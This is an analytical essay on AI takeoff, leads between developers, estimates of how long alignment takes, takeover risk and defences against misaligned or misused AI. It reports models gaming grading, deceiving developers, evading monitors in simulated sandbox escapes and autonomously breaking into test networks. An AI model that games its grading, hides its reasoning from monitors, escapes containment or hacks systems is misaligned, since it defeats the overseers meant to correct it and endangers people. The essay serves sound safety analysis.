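At ten times the normal research speed, a company makes 30 months of ordinary progress in three months. The table shows how much progress a three-month lead represents at several speeds. It assumes that the follower takes the same path three months later and that algorithms normally become 3.5 times more efficient each year.

| Research speed | Ordinary progress in three months | Leader's advantage in algorithms |
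|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months | 1.4-fold |
| 2 times | 6 months | 1.9-fold |
| 5 times | 15 months | 5-fold |
| 10 times | 30 months | 23-fold |
| 25 times | 75 months | 2,500-fold |

These figures hold only if the leader speeds up first and the follower reaches the same speed three months later. If both speed up on the same day, perhaps because the leader sells its research AI to everyone, the gap stays at three months of ordinary progress. At ten times the normal speed, the follower covers that in nine days. A company that wants to keep its lead therefore has a reason to use its best research AI only internally.

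A follower with fewer chips would fall further behind. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and works at ten times the normal speed for half a year, while the follower works at five times. The gap grows to 33 months of progress at normal speed, which would take the follower more than six months to cover at five times that speed.

Leaks shrink the gap between the leading developer and its rivals, because whoever steals a model can use it to do research as fast as the leader, at least as far as their chips allow. Stolen or published methods also help rivals catch up. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted the evidence to remove information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks that knowledge alone would help them.

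A cautious leader will also use some of its lead for safety work. A rival moving at ten times the normal speed would close a 30-month lead in three months. In that time, people doing safety research at the normal pace would get only three months of work done. AIs doing the research might get 30 months' worth done, if people could trust the results. The exaggerated reports in Epoch AI's test show why trusting them might be hard.

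OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach suggests how much of its lead a company might lose by pausing. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, which is about 15 percent of a three-month lead. When it tightened the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power used for experiments on that class of model fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved most of that computing power to other models. Restricting a single dangerous model may therefore hurt a company much less than a full pause, though it also slows the company's progress less.

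### Which speeds leave one draw, a few or many

Suppose rivals follow the first dangerous AI as quickly as they passed GPT-5, one after about three months, a second after six months and three more after eight months. Suppose also that the leader needs another five years of ordinary progress before it can stop everyone else. The five-year figure is only an illustration.

| Average speed of progress | Time the leader needs | Builders by then |
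|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 30 months | at least 6, plus anyone able to run an open-weight copy |
| 5 times | 12 months | at least 6, plus anyone able to run an open-weight copy |
| 10 times | 6 months | 2 or 3 |
| 25 times | 2.4 months | 1 |

Anthropic's present speed of development would leave time for many draws. A tenfold speed-up would leave time for a few, and it would take something like the 25-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from full automation to leave time for only one. Open-weight models have recently lagged the frontier by three to seven months, so even at ten times the normal speed, people downloading them could turn a few draws into many. Secrecy could reduce the number of draws, because rivals couldn't study an unreleased model the way they could study GPT-5, which was on sale.

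The amount of progress the leader needs matters as much as its speed. If it needed 19 years of ordinary progress instead of five, it would take nine months at 25 times the ordinary speed, long enough for all five followers to arrive.

The length of the window also depends on how early in takeoff AI becomes dangerous. If a superhuman coder is already dangerous, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate leaves 13 months before superintelligence, and many actors could build dangerous AI in that time. If AI becomes dangerous only once it is a superintelligent AI researcher, their simulation gives a median of about two months, and the leading developer would probably still be the only one with dangerous AI.

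Even a lone leader risks misalignment more than once, because it trains several generations of AI during takeoff. These risks are linked, because each generation helps build the next and a misaligned one could pass its aims on to every system that follows.

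## How long solving alignment is expected to take

An AI developer that spends part of its lead on safety has to guess how long alignment will take. Few people have published estimates, and they have estimated different things. Some assume that people do all the research, while others assume help from a vast number of AI systems. Forecasters also measure from different starting points and disagree about how safe an AI has to be before the problem counts as solved.

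### If people do the research alone

In his 2022 list of arguments, Yudkowsky estimated how long solving alignment would take in two hypothetical cases. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work reliably in practice, he thought they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, he thought they would work out the right ideas in about a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, meaning that whenever an AI destroyed everything, they could go back four years and try again.

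The six months reflect his belief that the solution is fairly simple once somebody has found it. He compares it to a change in neural network design. For decades, most networks used a complicated, fragile function in their artificial neurons, until researchers switched to a much simpler one that works better. The hundred years reflect how much he thinks depends on being able to fail and try again. Neither figure is a forecast. In reality people have a deadline and no retries, and he thinks either constraint alone would make alignment a grave threat by historical standards.

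Yudkowsky's standard for success is an AI that carries out a pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. McAleese's threshold of one in a thousand is far stricter. But Yudkowsky thought that nearly all the work is in making death less than near-certain, and that reducing the risk to under 5 percent would then take only slightly more effort. If he is right, the choice of threshold hardly changes how long alignment takes.

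Other researchers at MIRI, who have proposed an international agreement to hold back superintelligence until people can build it safely, think reaching that point could take decades. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding. They would also be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, so they expect solving alignment to take longer than the time available.

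Kokotajlo is a little less pessimistic. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he said a decade probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment if humans did all the research.

### If AI does much of the research

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run many copies of it. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. It would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

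Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. The four years end in July 2027, and nobody is close to claiming success. But the team lasted only ten months, so its end is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether four years would have been enough.

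Kokotajlo finds it plausible that AI researchers could solve alignment in a few years. He imagines a billion of them, as capable as human researchers, thinking a hundred times faster and honestly trying to help. In three years, each would do 300 years of thinking, three times as long as Yudkowsky's century. This comparison overstates their advantage, because they would still have to wait for experiments and would get no retries with a system strong enough to kill everyone. Kokotajlo's few years also begin only after somebody has built aligned AI researchers, which is itself a large part of the problem.

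He is sure that three months would be far too short, even with expert AI help, and thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. One reason is that developers can learn from a visible failure such as the Hugging Face breach, but not from a fault that a misaligned system hides until it is too late. He also expects the way AI works to change several times before superintelligence, with several training runs for each kind of system. If developers had to start again four times, losing four months each time, the delay would total 16 months. Some safety measures also slow training by using computing power.

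People who want a complete shutdown of frontier AI tend to reject the premise of these shorter estimates because, like Yudkowsky, they doubt that AI can be trusted with the hard parts of alignment research. Supporters of a controlled slowdown think people could control such systems long enough to get useful work out of them. If the first group is right, only the estimates for people working without AI help apply.

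Even honest AI researchers can't work much faster than people can check their work, if people insist on checking it. If checking a result takes a fifth as long as producing it by hand, AI can speed up the research at most fivefold, so six months would yield at most two and a half years of ordinary progress.

One way around this limit is for people to stop checking. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen in which the leading company eventually hands management of AI development to its AI systems. These systems have to be aligned, wise and competent enough that every AI they build is better in all three respects, but they don't have to be perfectly aligned.

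This is a weaker standard than a full solution, so people might reach it sooner, but small errors matter near the boundary between misalignment shrinking and growing with each generation. After ten generations, misalignment would fall to about a tenth of its original level if each generation had 20 percent less than the one before, but would rise to about six times the original level if each had 20 percent more.

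### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) starts with how much time different amounts of political will could provide, then asks how likely an AI takeover would still be.

| Plan | Who makes time for safety | Time gained | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff |
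| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | The company spends its lead on alignment, then quickly hands over to AI |
| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none | The team gets what safety research it can from limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Worried people try to build political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. The ten years are therefore a period after which he thinks a takeover would be unlikely, not his estimate of how long alignment takes. Researchers might have solved alignment by then, or people might be controlling AI systems by other means.

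Time explains only part of the difference of 68 percentage points. Plan A also has more money, less pressure to race and governments that take the danger seriously. Plan D's team has few chips and little influence over what its employer does. A careless company with a ten-year lead would benefit much less from that time than Plan A's governments would.

Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about Plan A. He told 80,000 Hours that there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the world followed the plan. His figure may cover more than AI takeover, so the two men might disagree less than they appear to. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and others developed, sets out the plan in detail as a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040. It gives something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

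Greenblatt and Larsen have since described how a company should spend its lead under Plan C, now assuming a lead of one to 12 months. They do not expect the plan to make the world safe. They write that a misaligned takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome", and they expect real companies to behave less sensibly.

Their default advice is to save the lead until AI is just capable enough to take over the research. A pause is worth more at that point because AI gets more done each month. A six-month pause yields 18 months of ordinary progress if AI makes alignment research three times as fast, and ten years if it makes it 20 times as fast. The company should also keep some of its lead for after the handover, since its AI systems will need time to align their successors.

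Waiting is risky because the company has to run increasingly capable systems before it begins the pause. Greenblatt and Larsen would stop earlier if the company could no longer control its systems. They accept some risk of losing control before the pause because they think a safer handover is worth it. The advice assumes that the company can tell when it has reached the right point and that its leaders will then stop.

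One option in the roadmap, if alignment looks too hard, is to copy human minds into computers so that people could think as fast as AI. With very low confidence, the roadmap's guess is that this would take three to five years once fairly powerful AI existed, given a huge effort costing perhaps trillions of dollars. A company with a lead of a few months couldn't wait that long.

### The success curve

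These estimates would be easier to compare on a graph of the chance of success against the years of lead spent on safety. The curve would show how much each extra month or year raises that chance.

Nobody has the data to draw the curve of how risk falls with more alignment work, so the three curves in the table are invented. Each shows the risk that remains, which starts at 75 percent with no lead and halves after six months, two years or 20 years of work.

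| Lead spent on safety | Risk halves every 6 months | Every 2 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 38% | 63% | 74% |
| 2 years | 5% | 38% | 70% |
| 10 years | under 0.1% | 2% | 53% |

On the steepest curve, a single company's six-month lead is enough to halve the risk, so it is worth trying very hard to persuade the leading company to use it. On the flattest curve, six months would barely reduce the risk, and even ten years would leave it above 50%. Someone who believes in the flattest curve will see little value in Plan C and will want a halt lasting decades.

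The real risk curve may not keep falling. Extra years might not help with a fault that no test can find, in which case the risk would level off. The risk could also stay flat for a long time and then drop when somebody has the right idea, as Yudkowsky's textbook suggests.

Supporters of Plan A have been trying to survey the people whose judgment on this they most respect, but the results don't seem to be public. One of the people running the survey expects large gains from having a lead of years or decades rather than none, and thinks people should give up on Plan A only if they are very sure that current methods will fail.

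Most existing surveys and forecasting questions don't measure how long alignment will take. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question about the time from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence, which measures the length of takeoff rather than the time alignment needs. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which suggests that many of them want more time but doesn't show how much. Leading figures in AI safety who met in early 2026 disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or only a hope.

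### The time available

Christiano gave the most prominent recent warning in November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die during a takeover or soon after.

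Christiano put the risk within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high. If the coin-flip risk were the same each year, it would be about 21 percent in the first year. Christiano expected much of the risk to come after the first year, but he also saw a meaningful risk within six to 12 months.

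In a podcast published the following week, he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year unless developers slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's finding on the pace of progress. He also said that securing the companies against theft would take months, possibly six to 12. By his figures, superintelligence might arrive before companies finished this preparation, which would not by itself align AI systems.

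Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) had already quoted him in September as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Other forecasts leave more time. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates AI research is the end of 2028. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive in two to three years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview from June 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin that his median date for AI able to take over the world was 2038, and he treats that date as the deadline for alignment. He couldn't rule out such AI arriving in nine months, and he warned people against picking whichever date suits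 them.

The table shows the years between the first dangerous AI and a working alignment method. It combines the time needed to solve alignment with the time available, assuming both periods start now.

| Alignment takes | Dangerous AI arrives in 1 year | In 3 years | In 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 0 | 0 |
| 5 years | 4 years | 2 years | 0 |
| 15 years | 14 years | 12 years | 3 years |
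| 30 years | 29 years | 27 years | 18 years |

If solving alignment takes five years, the solution will arrive well before Ord's median date, but two years late if dangerous AI arrives in three years. If it takes 30 years, the solution will be late in every column. Adopting the solution would add time to all these figures.

The table assumes that people can make steady progress on alignment research starting today. Other estimates assume that AI will do most of the research once it is good enough. If AI reaches that point only shortly before it becomes dangerous, a later arrival date for dangerous AI helps less than the table suggests. Success then depends on how long AI stays capable enough to do the research but too weak to take over. A fast takeoff shortens this period, and the main purpose of Plan A is to lengthen it.

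### Whether the gap is closing

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that monitoring, one of the main safeguards for AI agents, is getting less reliable. A monitor, usually another AI, reads an agent's reasoning and watches its actions so that it can step in before harm occurs. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing their reasoning down, and they can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

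The institute had warned in May that oversight would probably erode in this way unless somebody intervened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the research behind the December report, found that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

These results make the shorter estimates less believable, because those estimates rely on AI models doing research that people can trust. They do not show that the models have worse aims than before. But if a model can reason without leaving a readable record, people have to judge its research from the finished result. Ord told Wiblin that readable reasoning was an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety, and he thought that research that gave it up for much better performance could be among the most harmful ever done.

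AISI's October 2026 post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* found that capabilities had advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk. It added that risks now appear earlier, while AI is still in development.

Some researchers at AI companies are more hopeful about current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person if he had to pick, but he was still very worried about future models. He wrote this before the break-ins of 2026, which might or might not have changed his view.

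Hubinger illustrates the uncertainty with his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. The examples also differ widely in how long they have taken, though the scale doesn't measure time. Apollo landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal. P versus NP, a mathematical problem about what computers can solve quickly, has been open since 1971.

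Irving's view is similar to Hubinger's. He thinks the companies' plans for alignment might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman. Such evidence may be hard to get because, as Yudkowsky argued in 2022, many problems, including deliberate deception of the developers, may first appear only in very capable systems. If the problems appear one after another and deception comes about halfway through, around half of them are still to come when researchers first see it.

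Christiano told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The chance that at least one works could still be higher. For example, three independent approaches with a 40 percent chance each would give a 78 percent chance of at least one success. But approaches that all depend on people recognising good behaviour could easily fail for the same reason, and nobody could be sure beforehand which one had worked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano's picture is very close to the one he might have given in 2016, except for the timing. Ten years of research have taught people a lot about real AI systems, but on this account the central problem remains and the deadline is much nearer.

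### Methods that are good enough to sell

Christiano expects that fixing faulty scoring in training, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, will help for the next few generations of models. He does not expect this to be enough for superintelligence. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his worry that models are learning to game the grading. Better grading could remove obvious cheating but leave the kind graders can't see.

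Researchers at Anthropic have described a practical approach with this weakness. Developers train a model and audit it in several ways at once, such as by examining its internal workings. If they find signs of misalignment, they work out the likely cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, "as best we can tell", or they change plans after repeated failures.

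The value of these audits depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, and audits catch four out of five of those and never reject a good one. If developers keep trying until a model passes, one passing model in six is misaligned. If nine attempts in ten go wrong, almost two thirds of passing models are misaligned with the same audits. Repeated attempts also favour faults that the audits miss, since developers throw out the models whose faults are caught.

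A partial method can also lead more developers to run dangerous AI. Suppose that without it, five careful developers refuse to run such AI and one reckless developer runs it at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. A new method then cuts the risk of each system to 5 percent, and all six developers go ahead. If their risks are independent, the total risk rises to 26 percent, even though each system is safer. If only four developers went ahead, the total would be slightly below 20 percent.

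The risks from developers using the same method might well be correlated, which would lower the total risk, though not below 5 percent. A partial method can also help researchers find a better one by making AI systems reliable enough to do some of the work. A partial method does the most harm when people mistake it for a full solution, because visible failures then stop and governments and companies lose a reason to slow down.

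### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | What counts as success | When the clock starts | AI labour | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, with a textbook from the future | An aligned superintelligence | When the textbook arrives | None assumed | 6 months |
| Yudkowsky, with unlimited retries | Knowing which ideas work | At the first attempt | None assumed | About 100 years |
| MIRI's treaty proposal | People can build superintelligence safely | At the start of a halt | Not the basis of the plan | Possibly decades |
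| OpenAI's goal | Core technical problems solved, with evidence that convinces other researchers | July 2023 | Many copies of an automated researcher | 4 years |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | No AI takeover (93% likely) | When governments secure the extra time | A great deal | 10 years |
| Kokotajlo, people alone | A superintelligence that shares human values | Not stated | None | Probably over 10 years |
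| Kokotajlo, with AI | The same | Once aligned AI researchers exist | A billion, at 100 times human speed | A few years |

Of these figures, Yudkowsky's are thought experiments, OpenAI's was a target, and the rest are personal judgments. None comes from data on how fast alignment research advances or from a model of its progress. Forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive are also uncertain, but forecasters can check them against measured trends in what AI can do. Alignment research has no comparable measure of how much of the problem remains.

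## How soon defences could contain dangerous AI

The window could also close while alignment is still unsolved, if defences become good enough that one more misaligned or misused system no longer threatens catastrophe. It would then matter much less how many actors can build dangerous AI.

The more draws the defences face, the better they have to be. Suppose one draw in ten produces a system that attempts something catastrophic, either for its own ends or on its owner's orders. The table shows the total risk if the attempts are independent.

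| Defences fail against | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of attempts | 40% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 attempt in 20 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 attempt in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Defences that stop 19 attempts out of 20 might be good enough when only ten companies have a model, but not when a hundred groups have downloaded one. Most security work doesn't have to meet such a strict standard. A bank can lose a little money to fraud every year and still be defending itself well, because it can absorb the loss.

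### The adaptation buffer

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, published in 2025, deals with how much time defenders have to prepare. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping AI that could help terrorists kill on a large scale out of their hands. Toner agrees that the danger is real, but thinks the attempt would fail if it had to last more than a couple of years. Her argument has four steps:

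1. Training the best model in the world costs more and more.
2. Once somebody has reached a certain level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly.
3. A dangerous ability therefore appears first in a few expensive models and later becomes available to almost anyone.
4. In between, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer.

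Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for policy. A frontier target covers whichever models are currently the best. These keep getting more expensive, so regulators have only a few developers to watch. A fixed-capability target covers every system that can do a certain thing, such as helping a novice make smallpox, and the number of people to watch grows every year. She compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

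If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, as Yudkowsky's argument assumes, keeping dangerous AI from spreading will get harder every year. But if a system is dangerous only while it is close to the best in the world, regulators can concentrate on the most advanced systems.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access to an ability, for example by keeping their newest models private for a while. Researchers can also forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

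Many of the preparations don't involve AI. Governments can train the staff of power and water companies, for instance, or plan how the economy would recover from a large cyberattack.

Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't like humanity's chances. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking. She doesn't extend the argument to AI takeover, because people have long experience of powerful tools in bad hands but none of machines more capable than themselves.

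Delaying wider release also does not protect against a misaligned system that acts as soon as its developer runs it. Only an earlier forecast gives people more time to prepare for that first run, although the delay may still help against systems that other actors run later.

### Where a defence can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by when they interrupt a harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive. Defence, in the paper's narrower sense, stops the use from causing its first harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. For a cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance includes treaties that help police catch attackers, defence includes AI that finds and fixes security flaws, and remedy includes backup generators in hospitals.

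Several imperfect layers can together make a strong defence. If each of three layers stops 80 percent of the attacks that reach it, only 0.8 percent get through all three. With ten attacks a year, the chance that at least one gets through in a given year is about 8 percent. If an attack leaves nobody able to repair the damage, only the first two layers count, and the yearly risk rises to 34 percent. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, which is doubtful if an intelligent attacker studies all of them beforehand.

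Bernardi and colleagues also apply their scheme to loss of control, using the example of institutions that gradually come to rely on AI. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes decisions until AI has proved trustworthy (avoidance), require human oversight and audits (defence), and remove harmful AI systems from important roles (remedy). The remedy works only while people still have the power to remove the AI, so it doesn't cover systems that have already entrenched themselves.

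Adaptation also takes time, because people have to identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and check whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### How more effort changes the balance

AI will help both attackers and defenders, and the effect may depend on how much it helps. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study this with a simple model of software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, each searching at random. Defenders fix every flaw they find. The number of flaws that only the attackers know about is, on average,

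A × (1 − D/N)

The table shows what happens in a system with 100 flaws if both sides improve equally.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attackers to use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions. A wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an army can go round the shorter one.

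Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. A full defence at any point must stop an attack there, and defenders must be able to afford a full defence at every point. At lower spending, some points must be open to attack. A breakthrough at one point must be enough for the attacker to achieve something. They doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, but think defence against drone swarms might. They leave attacks with pathogens to later research.

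The favourable end of the curve may be hard to reach. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the period, but programmers change software all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders have to find most flaws faster than new ones appear. Fixing a flaw in the source code also doesn't protect people who haven't installed the update. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks from Firefox fixes that users had not yet received.

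Some people take comfort from history. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, points to a chart of deaths in conflict that shows no long-run trend despite huge changes in weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure how easy it is to attack. For example, countries with very destructive weapons may avoid using them. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears of a badly upset balance to predictions that dwindling oil supplies would ruin civilisation. People do respond to growing threats, but the comparison is reassuring only if they have time to respond before the worst attack.

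### Cybersecurity in 2026

Cybersecurity has the best evidence on both attack and defence. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by AISI. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Less than eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI and a security firm had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and had not planted any weaknesses in it. GPT-6.2 Astra got in 12 times out of 12, in a median time of 15.4 hours and at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every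 time. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to last much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Alert staff might well notice an intrusion that takes most of a day. AISI also switched off the safeguards that public users face. AISI still thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a general goal.

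Real attackers have been less inventive so far. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents worked faster and more cheaply than people but exploited no new kinds of weakness. The NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

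The difference between the tests and the real attacks fits Toner's account, because many attackers were using cheap open models while AISI was testing the newest closed ones. If the best open models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, anyone with enough chips could run a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra by about June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements of the lag don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

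Defenders are using the time to fix flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in October alone. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this kind of effort eventually favours defence. But preventable attacks still succeed when organisations neglect basic security. Attackers reportedly used an AI tool to break into the European Commission's systems that same month.

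David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers, for reasons summarised in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An AI agent can tell whether an attack worked and try something else if it didn't, but it often has no clear signal of whether a defence worked. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad update or firewall rule can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each risky action and answer for it. Chismon thinks autonomous defence will take time and research, and that organisations shouldn't wait for it.

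Toner expects a dangerous transition even if AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she compared a teenager who downloads a new model with the thousands of American companies that run critical infrastructure. The teenager can start at once, but the companies must work through very old software and decide which systems they can safely update. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to install security updates within hours. A modern software company might manage this, but a water company with decades-old equipment probably can't.

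### Vaccines, screening and stockpiles

For biological attacks, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and preparing to make vaccines quickly. She doesn't say how long these measures would take, but Covid and recent American policy give some idea.

Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020. On December 2, less than 11 months later, Britain authorised the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. Making and delivering the doses took longer, and only about half the world's people were fully vaccinated by the end of 2021. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to cut the time before a vaccine's first authorisation to 100 days. Meeting that target would save many lives in a pandemic, but factories would still have to make billions of doses.

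Screening DNA orders depends more on politics than on science, since many companies that make DNA already do it. President Biden ordered new screening rules in October 2023. From April 2025, 18 months after the order, researchers with federal funding would have had to buy DNA only from companies that screen, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Stockpiled masks can protect people against a new disease, because a good mask filters out any airborne germ. Governments can buy masks long before an attack, but they have to keep paying for them. The United States handed out most of its stockpiled N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and still hadn't replaced most of them when Covid arrived.

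| Defence | Time |
|---|---|
| Designing, building and securing AISI's hardest test network | 5 months |
| First authorised Covid vaccine, from the genome | Under 11 months |
| American DNA screening, from the order to the planned start | 18 months |
| Covid vaccines for half the world, from the genome | About 2 years |

Only the first row fits within a buffer of six or seven months, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into that network every time. Biological abilities may spread at a different speed from hacking abilities, but open models have recently been only three to four months behind in general ability.

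With a six-month buffer, a defence that takes 18 months can still be ready in time if people start a year before the first model has the dangerous ability, or persuade developers to keep such models private for an extra year. This makes better forecasting, Toner's second way to lengthen the buffer, especially important. Masks and screening suit an early start because they don't depend on which pathogen an attacker chooses. Most vaccines do, so people can prepare the factories in advance but not the vaccine itself.

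The threat also grows while people prepare for it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this was about half the doubling time AISI had estimated three months earlier. If tasks kept doubling in length every 4.7 months, they would become about two and a half times as long during a buffer of six or seven months. A defence built for today's best model might therefore be ready by the time open models match that model, but too weak for the newest closed model.

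### Aligned AIs against a misaligned one

All these defences deal mainly with people who misuse AI. It is harder to say whether aligned AIs could contain a similarly capable misaligned AI. Karnofsky's condition for success requires that they can, at least when cautious actors have far more systems than incautious ones.

The defenders would have some advantages besides numbers. They control the machines, so they can inspect the software, disconnect computers and restore them from backups. They can also look for flaws before any misaligned system appears. AI systems trained in similar ways may look for flaws in the same places, so an aligned AI might find most of the flaws that a misaligned one of the same generation would use. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that more overlap between the two sides' discoveries favours the defender.

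But the misaligned AI may need only one flaw. Suppose a network has 1,000 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and defenders have fixed 900 of them. An attacker that finds ten flaws at random has a 65 percent chance of finding at least one that hasn't been fixed. If the defenders have fixed 990, the chance is about 10 percent. Having far more resources helps the defenders a lot, but they have to use them to fix almost every flaw.

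The attacker can also act without permission, while the defending AIs might have to wait for a person to approve each step, so Chismon's argument would apply strongly here. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against AISI's network took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A similar attack that started at midnight would end before most office staff arrived. People could let the defending AIs act alone, but they would then have to trust those systems with the power to shut down hospitals or banks.

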